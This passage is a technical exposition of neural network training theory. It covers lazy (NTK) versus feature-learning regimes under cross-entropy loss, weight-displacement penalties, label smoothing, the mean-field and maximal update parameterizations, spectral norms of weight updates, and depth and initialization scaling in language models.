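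The bound on progress contains a term that grows by ηε/2 per step, so the argument works only for T steps. The required width grows like $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$, so the argument cannot reach a target loss of zero at any finite width. Earlier proofs for cross-entropy required much wider networks. Nitanda and Suzuki needed a width of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for smooth activations because they bounded the sum of the errors with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces a factor of $\sqrt T$.

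### Why a margin needs less width than an eigenvalue

Squared loss requires an exact value at every example, so the proofs have to cover the error pattern that is hardest to correct, the one with the smallest eigenvalue. Classification requires only that outputs have the right sign and are large enough. Two inputs with nearly identical gradients always make the smallest eigenvalue small, but they make the margin small only if their labels conflict, because otherwise the same change in the weights moves both outputs in the right direction.

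With a fixed margin, the required width depends only weakly on the number of examples. For a target loss of 0.01 and a failure probability of 10%, going from a thousand examples to a million raises the required width by 25%. The same change raises the bound of Du and colleagues, which is of order N⁶, by a factor of 10¹⁸ if their eigenvalue stays the same. Lowering the target loss from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ raises the required width by a factor of 3.4, although the number of steps rises much more.

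The widths are still impractical, because they grow like $1/\gamma^8$. Even at the largest possible margin of ½, a thousand examples require about two billion neurons, and at γ = 0.1 they require about 8 × 10¹⁴.

Ji and Telgarsky show how the margin depends on the data:

- If a linear classifier separates the inputs with margin $\gamma_0$, then γ can be $\gamma_0/2$.
- In the noisy 2-XOR problem, the label depends on which of the first two coordinates is nonzero, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. The margin is at least 1/(60d). Since there can be $2^d$ examples, this falls only like 1/log N.
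- With random labels, the margin is at most $1/\sqrt{20N}$ with probability 0.9. The required width then grows at least like N⁴, so the advantage over squared loss largely disappears.

The margin is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Some polynomial dependence on 1/γ is unavoidable for this kind of proof. In the 2-XOR problem with d at least 20, if a network has at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ neurons, then with probability at least ½ no weight displacement can separate the classes under the linear approximation given by the initial gradients. Gradient descent might still succeed at such a width, but only by leaving the lazy regime.

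### A penalty on distance from the initial weights

Another way to keep the weights close is to change the loss so that it has a finite minimizer. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* adds a penalty on the displacement,

$$C\big(f(w)\big)+\frac\beta2\|w-w_0\|^2 ,$$

where C is the cross-entropy summed over the training examples and β > 0 sets the penalty's strength. In the one-weight example, the weight stops where $1/(1+e^w)=\beta w$. With β = 0.01 this happens at w ≈ 3.36, where the cross-entropy is 0.034. With β = 0.001, it happens at w ≈ 5.25, where the cross-entropy is 0.005. A weaker penalty lets the model fit better and move farther, but the distance stays finite.

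For any network, gradient flow never increases the penalized loss, which starts at the initial cross-entropy $C_0$ because the displacement is initially zero. Since $C$ cannot be negative, the displacement never exceeds $\sqrt{2C_0/\beta}$. In the NTK parameterization, $C_0$ stays bounded with high probability as $m$ grows.

The paper proves more for wide networks with smooth activation functions. The matrix of second derivatives of the penalized loss has three parts:

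$$J^\top C''J \;+\; \sum_i\frac{\partial C}{\partial f_i}H_i \;+\; \beta I .$$

Here $H_i$ is the Hessian of output i with respect to the weights. The first part has no negative eigenvalues if C is a convex function of the outputs. The second is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, if the slope of C is bounded. The third adds β to every eigenvalue. In a wide enough network, every eigenvalue is therefore at least β/2 throughout a fixed ball around $w_0$, and the gradient shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\beta\eta_0t/2}$, where $\eta_0$ is the learning rate. The weights therefore travel only a finite distance and never leave the ball.

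Cross-entropy meets both assumptions, even when the labels are certain. The network's outputs then stay within order $1/\sqrt m$ of those of its linearized model, up to logarithmic factors, for all time and for every input in a bounded set. Unlike the proofs for squared loss, this proof does not require the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive. The width must grow as the penalty weakens, because making the second part smaller than $\beta/2$ requires $m$ of order $N^2/\beta^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

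The convexity requirement excludes the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which is not convex in the output. For one example with target probability 0.5, an initial output of 5.5 and β = 0.01, the penalized loss has two local minima, according to the paper.

Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, does not have the same effect. Its penalty is already large at the start of training, since the initial weights are not zero. In the widened two-layer network, it shrinks both the kernel and the output until the data has almost no influence on training. The paper cites a result of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that gradient flow with this decay sends the output of an infinitely wide network to zero.

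### Targets that are never certain

Even without a penalty, cross-entropy has a finite minimizer if every class has a positive target probability. The common technique of label smoothing replaces labels of 0 and 1 with such targets. With two classes and targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is smallest when the output is log 9 ≈ 2.2. In the ±1 network, if the output starts at zero, each weight moves only $2.2/\sqrt m$ in total.

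For cross-entropy loss, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* proves that gradient flow converges exponentially and moves the weights only a bounded distance. The proof resembles those for squared loss and again requires a positive smallest eigenvalue. It also requires the squared slope of the loss to be at least 2μ times the gap between the loss and its minimum, for some μ > 0. Adding the same number to all of the network's raw outputs does not change the softmax probabilities, so the comparison with the linearized model applies to the probabilities, not the raw outputs.

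The constant μ can be extremely small. For cross-entropy, the proof gives $\mu=\tfrac12e^{-C_0/p}$, where p is the smallest target probability and $C_0$ bounds the initial loss. For 1,000 two-class examples whose outputs start near zero, $C_0$ is about 693, and with p = 0.05 the exponent is about −14,000. The estimate is pessimistic because it allows a single example to account for the entire loss. The required width grows as μ falls, so the theorem is of little use for networks of ordinary size.

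The experiments show a similar difference between the two methods. They follow Yu and colleagues in using four-layer networks trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits. With hard labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it converged, but only after moving noticeably from its initial value. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even in fairly narrow networks.

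A second experiment used one-dimensional data in three classes, similar to the data used by Liu and colleagues. They had found that the kernel of a network with a softmax output changes at every width. In the second experiment, the kernel measured after the softmax also changed, even with smoothing or a penalty, but the kernel measured before the softmax stayed nearly constant. Both measurements are consistent with the theorem, which treats the softmax as part of the loss, so the network itself has a linear output.

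## The same network under other width scalings

The results for cross-entropy, like those for squared loss, depend on the factor of $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum over neurons. If $1/m$ replaces it in the ±1 network, the output becomes

$$f(w)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_jw_j .$$

The derivative with respect to $w_j$ is now $a_j/m$, so the kernel is $m\times1/m^2=1/m$. At a fixed learning rate, training slows down as the network widens. A learning rate of $\eta m$ prevents this, and each step again multiplies the residual by $1-\eta$. Starting from a residual $r$, weight j moves by $-r\,a_j$ in total, a distance of |r| at every width. The displacement of the full weight vector is $\sqrt m\,|r|$, and the relative displacement is about |r|, or 100% for a residual of size 1. As with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, no training method can fit the target with a shorter displacement.

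Even so, training is lazy here, because the network is linear in its weights and its kernel cannot change. That stops being true if both layers train, as in the widened two-layer network $f=\frac1m\sum_j u_jv_j$. With a learning rate of $\eta m$, the kernel that governs training is $K=\frac1m\sum_j(u_j^2+v_j^2)$, and gradient flow gives

$$K_t^2=K_0^2+4\,(f_t^2-f_0^2).$$

The last term, which was divided by $m$ with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, now has the same size at every width. The table compares the two factors when the kernel starts at 2, the output starts at 0 and the target is 1.

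| | Factor 1/√m, m = 100 | Factor 1/√m, m = 10,000 | Factor 1/m, any large width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical movement of a weight of size 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| Growth of the kernel | 0.5% | 0.005% | 41% |

### The mean-field limit

With the factor $1/m$, the output is an average over neurons. For one hidden layer and a single number x as input, it is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\varphi(w_jx).$$

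A gradient step with learning rate $\eta m$ changes the weights of neuron j to

$$w_j'=w_j-\eta\chi\,v_j\,\varphi'(w_jx)\,x,\qquad v_j'=v_j-\eta\chi\,\varphi(w_jx),$$

where χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The width appears in neither formula. It matters only through χ, which depends on the average over all the neurons and is the same for every neuron.

At initialization the $v_j$ have mean zero and are independent of the $w_j$, so the average is of order $1/\sqrt m$, which is close to zero in a wide network. The value of χ then hardly depends on the random draw. Each neuron's new weights are the same function of its old weights, so the neurons are still nearly independent samples from one distribution, and the new output is close to a mean over that distribution. The same argument applies at each later step. In the limit of infinite width, training changes a probability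 distribution over neurons, and a typical neuron's weights move a distance that does not depend on m. Theorists call this the mean-field limit.

Four groups derived it in 2018 for continuous training time. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved a version for any fixed number of stochastic gradient steps. They also found that with linear activations, the infinitely wide network behaves exactly like a small finite one, which needs only two neurons when there is a single input and a single output. One neuron starts with input weight 0 and output weight 1, and the other starts with input weight 1 and output weight 0. This two-neuron network has an initial kernel of 2 and an initial output of 0, like the network in the last column of the table.

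### A family with three exponents

Yang and Hu place these choices in one family of parameterizations for networks with L hidden layers. Three kinds of exponent define a member of the family:

- The network multiplies the trainable weights of layer l by $m^{-a_l}$ before using them.
- Those trainable weights start as normal random numbers with variance $m^{-2b_l}$.
- The learning rate is $\eta\,m^{-c}$, where η does not depend on width.

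Adding θ to every $a_l$ while subtracting θ from every $b_l$ and 2θ from c leaves the functions the network computes unchanged throughout training. This exchange between multiplier, initial variance and learning rate relates the standard and NTK parameterizations, except in the first layer.

Yang and Hu consider only parameterizations that are stable, meaning that activations start at ordinary size and that neither they nor the outputs blow up during training as m grows. They also require that training change the output. Under these conditions, training changes the activations of the last hidden layer by order $m^{-\rho}$, where

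$$\rho=\min\big(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1},\;2a_{L+1}+c\big)+c-1+\min_{l\le L}\,(2a_l+s_l),$$

with $s_1=1$ and $s_l=0$ for the other layers. The first minimum describes the size of the output weights, which sets the size of the gradients that reach the hidden layers. The initial output weights are of order $m^{-(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1})}$, training changes them by order $m^{-(2a_{L+1}+c)}$, and the larger of the two counts. The multiplier and the learning rate together contribute $c+2a_l$. The −1 is there because a hidden neuron has m inputs, whose contributions to the change add up instead of cancelling. A neuron in the first layer has a fixed number of inputs, so $s_1$ removes the −1.

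If ρ = 0, the hidden activations and the normalized inner products between activations for different inputs change by amounts that do not vanish as width grows. If ρ > 0, both changes vanish, and the network's outputs follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Every stable parameterization that trains at all falls into exactly one of these two cases. The theorem applies to a fixed number of steps and assumes tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. Some assumption about the activation function is necessary, because a linear network that trains only its first layer, such as the ±1 network with the factor $1/m$, can have both changing activations and a fixed kernel.

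The table assumes at least two hidden layers, except in the mean-field row. Exponents are in the order first layer, hidden layers, output layer.

| Parameterization | Multiplier a | Initial scale b | Learning rate c | ρ | Infinite-width behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate not reduced | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 0 | −1 | blows up |
| Standard, learning rate of order 1/m | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | ½ | fixed kernel |
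| NTK | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | ½ | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0, none, 1 | 0, none, 0 | −1 | 0 | activations change |
| Maximal update | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | activations change |

For one hidden layer, shifting the mean-field exponents by θ = −½ gives those of the maximal update parameterization, so the two parameterizations are the same.

In every parameterization with ρ = 0, the initial output vanishes as m grows. When activations change by an amount of order 1 in the direction of the output weights, the m contributions to the output add up, so the output stays bounded only if the output weights are of order $1/m$ or smaller. At initialization the contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so weights this small give an output of order $1/\sqrt m$ at most.

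### From the standard parameterization to maximal update

Without a reduced learning rate, the standard parameterization fails at the first step. Yang and Hu show this with a linear network $f=v\cdot Wh$, where h is the first hidden layer, W is an m × m matrix and only W trains. One step with learning rate $\eta m^{-c}$ changes the output by

$$-\eta\,m^{-c}\,\chi\,\|v\|^2\|h\|^2 .$$

Since $\|v\|^2$ is about 1 and $\|h\|^2$ is about m, the change is of order $m^{1-c}$. At m = 10,000, with η = 0.1, χ = 1 and c = 0, one step changes the output by about 1,000. Setting c = 1 keeps the output change of order 1, but then the second hidden layer's activations change only by order $1/\sqrt m$.

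The compromise c = ½ does not work either. The activations change by order 1 in the first step, but the output changes by order $\sqrt m$, because the change in the activations points along the output weights. Dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ fixes this. The gradients for W shrink by the same factor, and with a learning rate that does not depend on width, both the activations and the output change by order 1.

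The first layer needs a separate correction because training its weights would still change its activations only by order $1/m$. Yang and Hu start these weights $\sqrt m$ times smaller and multiply them by $\sqrt m$ inside the network. This leaves the initial function unchanged but raises the layer's effective learning rate by a factor of $m$. The result is the maximal update parameterization. Up to the exchange of exponents described above, it is the only stable choice in the family in which training every weight matrix has an effect of order 1 and the initial output weights also pass on changes of order 1.

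In a test of the predicted learning rates on ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, the largest usable rate stayed constant with width under maximal update, whereas it fell like $1/m$ in the standard parameterization. The theorem rules out features that change in the standard parameterization only if the outputs stay bounded for every loss it covers. Cross-entropy has a bounded slope, so training can tolerate growing outputs. This is consistent with the finding that hidden layers of standard transformers can keep learning features as they widen.

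### How a hidden weight matrix moves

The maximal update parameterization moves the individual hidden weights very little. Consider an m × m matrix between two hidden layers, whose entries start at size $1/\sqrt m$. A step on one example changes it by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,\chi\,\delta\,\alpha^\top ,$$

where α is the vector of incoming activations and δ holds the sensitivities of the output to the receiving neurons. Entries of α are of order 1. Counting the division by $\sqrt m$, the output weights are of order $1/m$, and backpropagation through a random matrix preserves that typical size, so entries of δ are of order $1/m$ too. Each entry of W therefore moves by order $1/m$.

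The initial matrix has a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt m$. The change has $m^2$ entries of order $1/m$, so its norm is of order 1. The relative displacement therefore falls like $1/\sqrt m$.

But the effect on the next layer is

$$\Delta W\,\alpha=-\eta\,\chi\,\delta\,\|\alpha\|^2 .$$

Since $\|\alpha\|^2$ is of order m and the entries of δ are of order $1/m$, every pre-activation changes by order 1. At m = 10,000, each of a neuron's incoming weights starts with a magnitude of about 0.01 and moves by about 0.0001. As in the original ±1 network, the contributions of the initial weights partly cancel, leaving about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, while the contributions of the weight changes add up without cancelling to about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

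By contrast, in the kernel limit with the standard parameterization, each entry of $W$ moves by only order $m^{-3/2}$, and pre-activations change by order $1/\sqrt m$.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) proposes measuring the movement by the spectral norm. A random matrix stretches all directions by similar amounts, so its Frobenius norm combines the stretches in about m directions, while its spectral norm is the largest single stretch, about 2 here. The matrix $\delta\alpha^\top$ acts on a single direction, so its two norms are equal. The table omits constants.

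| | Kernel limit | At m = 10,000 | Maximal update | At m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an entry of initial size 1/√m | 1/m^1.5 | 0.000001 | 1/m | 0.0001 |
| Relative change, Frobenius norm | 1/m | 0.01% | 1/√m | 1% |
| Relative change, spectral norm | 1/√m | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| Change in a pre-activation of size 1 | 1/√m | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Small movement of the weights therefore does not imply lazy training. A wide network's hidden matrix can stay within 1% of its initial value in Euclidean length while the activations it produces change completely. Training can also be lazy when the weights move a lot, as in the ±1 network with the factor $1/m$, whose weights move by 100% while its kernel never changes. Under maximal update, only the hidden matrices combine small relative movement with non-lazy training, because the input and output weights move by a fixed fraction of their own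 size.

Yang and colleagues generalize this to any layer, where the spectral norms of the weight matrix and of its update should both be of order $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$, with $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ the numbers of input and output neurons. Their elementary argument for several examples assumes that the batch size does not grow with width and that updates do not cancel one another. In measurements on CIFAR-10 with hidden layers of 300 neurons, updates stayed concentrated in a few directions even for large batches. The stable rank of the updates, which is the squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm, remained below 10 out of a possible 300.

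They also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on 200 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, at widths from 16 to 4,096, until the loss was below 0.01. Under maximal update, the relative change in the second layer's pre-activations and the relative spectral change in its weight matrix both stayed roughly constant with width. In the NTK parameterization, both fell like $1/\sqrt m$. The relative Frobenius change in the weight matrix fell with width even under maximal update.

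Yang and colleagues suggest reading the measurements of Lee and colleagues in this light. Those measurements used the Frobenius norm, in which the relative movement shrinks with width in both cases, but at different rates. The hidden matrices moved by a relative distance of order $1/m$, as the kernel limit predicts, rather than $1/\sqrt m$.

### Do features change in the kernel limit?

A dispute about the kernel limit also arises from the choice of measure. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that although each hidden neuron's change vanishes in a wide network, the change in the whole layer does not, so features evolve even in the "lazy" regime. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on part of the Wikipedia text collection text8. The vector of last-hidden-layer activations moved a distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000,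 while no single neuron's activation changed by more than about 0.1 on average over the inputs.

The kernel theory already implies that the distance the feature vector moves stays of order 1. The vector has length of order $\sqrt m$, so its relative change is only of order $1/\sqrt m$. Yang and Hu count features as changing only when the vector moves a distance of order $\sqrt m$, so the two papers do not contradict each other on the size of the effect.

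The experiment is weak evidence about the limit because its runs did not follow the scaling of the kernel limit. Tripling the width should have left the distance about the same and reduced the largest single change by a factor of about 1.7. Instead, the distance more than doubled and the largest change rose from 0.096 to 0.138.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also state a theorem that the inner product between two inputs' hidden activations changes during training with probability 1. They do not divide this inner product by m, and they keep the last hidden layer finite while the other layers become infinitely wide. The undivided inner product can change by order 1, but it is itself of order m, so the relative change is negligible in a wide layer. One step of their proof is also wrong. They claim that the product of an output weight and the network's output, divided by $\sqrt m$, converges to a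 neuron's initial activation, but with a fixed number of outputs this term goes to zero.

Their better point is that the small changes matter collectively, as Jacot and colleagues said in 2018. Yang and Hu make the same point by splitting the change in the output of a network with hidden activations x and output weights V:

$$\Delta f=V_0\,\Delta x+\Delta V\,x_0+\Delta V\,\Delta x .$$

In the kernel limit, the first term is of order 1 because the change in the activations is aligned with the initial output weights. The hidden layer therefore contributes to fitting the data. Only the last term, which combines changes in both layers, vanishes. In the mean-field limit, all three terms contribute.

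In the kernel limit, training does not produce a representation that a new task can use. A common form of transfer learning replaces the output layer and trains the new one on the hidden activations. The usefulness of these activations depends on their normalized inner products. If these are the same as at initialization, the earlier training does not help with the new task. Yang and Hu prove that in the kernel limit it does not help even if the whole network continues to train with the new output layer.

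The difference shows up in Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their context. The networks were trained on text8 and tested on analogies such as "woman is to man as queen is to what?" Maximal update networks answered 41.6% correctly at width 256, 42.6% at width 1,024 and 43.3% in the infinite-width limit. In the kernel limit, the word vectors stayed random and accuracy was practically zero.

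St-Arnaud and colleagues object that this result depends on a linear network and on inputs that represent each word by its own coordinate, which make the initial vectors of different words independent. They are right that with ReLU and a second hidden layer the vectors are correlated from the start. But by symmetry every pair of different words has the same correlation, about 0.32, so the initial vectors still contain no information about which words are related. The classification theorem does not rely on linear activations either, because its assumptions exclude them.

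Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe representations in the lazy limit as "essentially frozen". This description is accurate for the normalized features of a very wide layer.

### Language models

Most large language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, whose steps do not shrink when gradients do. If each of a neuron's $m$ incoming weights moves by the learning rate, and these changes all push the neuron's pre-activation in the same direction, the pre-activation changes by order $m$ times the learning rate. The learning rate for hidden matrices should therefore fall like $1/m$. Yang and colleagues extend the spectral rule to such optimizers, and *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification of parameterizations to them.

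This scaling is useful in practice because a learning rate tuned on a narrow model also suits a wide one. Simon and colleagues count this transfer of settings from small to large models as one way theory has begun to help practice. However, Yang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the vast majority of systems used standard initialization with the same learning rate in every layer.

Depth can make a network lazy even if its width scaling is right. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, study transformers with L layers that update their hidden state by

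$$h^{l+1}=h^l+L^{-p}\,F_l(h^l),$$

where $F_l$ is an attention or feed-forward block and p is ½ or 1. They call a layer lazy if the features it learns stay close to their linearization in the weights. In their terms, feature learning is complete when every layer's representation remains nonlinear in its own weights and in those of all earlier layers. Among the exponents from ½ to 1, only p = 1 achieves this at large depth, and they call the resulting parameterization CompleteP.

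An estimate from their learning rates shows why. The rate for hidden weights scales like $L^{p-1}$, so at p = ½ each block's output changes by order $1/\sqrt L$. The linear parts of these changes add up over the layers to $L\times L^{-1/2}\times L^{-1/2}=1$. The quadratic parts are of order $1/L$ per block and add up to only $L\times L^{-1/2}\times L^{-1}=1/\sqrt L$, or about a tenth at 100 layers. At p = 1, each block's output changes by order 1, and the linear and quadratic parts both add up to order 1. The p = ½ case resembles a wide network in the kernel limit, except that the change is spread over many layers instead of many neurons.

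Dey and colleagues trained models with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed stable across depths only for p = 1. This contradicted earlier work by Greg Yang and colleagues, who had argued that p = ½ was best in practice and that settings could not truly transfer across depth for any p. With 20 training tokens per parameter, CompleteP models of 1.9 billion parameters reached the same loss as maximal update models with 11.8% less computation when both had their best shape. For models with 179 layers, the saving was 34.4%.

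These savings reflect poor tuning as well as laziness. The learning rates came from tuning two-layer models, and outside CompleteP the best rate changes with depth, so the deep maximal update models were poorly tuned. That probably accounts for part of the larger saving at 179 layers.

Another way to let weights move further relative to their initial values is to make those values smaller. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the standard initial size of $1/\sqrt m$ with $1/m$ in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, where m is the number of inputs to a layer. At m = 2,048, this reduces a typical weight from 0.022 to 0.0005, so a movement of order $1/m$ is no longer small relative to the weight. With the smaller initialization, the stable rank of the first-layer matrices they tracked dropped steeply early in training and then rose again, as the rows first aligned along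 a few directions and later spread out. With standard initialization, it declined only slowly.

Smaller initial weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced the fading gain to a small constant in the normalization layers, which dominated once the activations became tiny, and to attention concentrating too heavily on the first token. After they reduced the constant and added gates to the attention outputs, the gain persisted at larger sizes, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks was 25.0% instead of 22.5%. Initial weights smaller than $1/m$ increased the loss because the blocks then contributed too little to the hidden state for the network to transform its input early in training.
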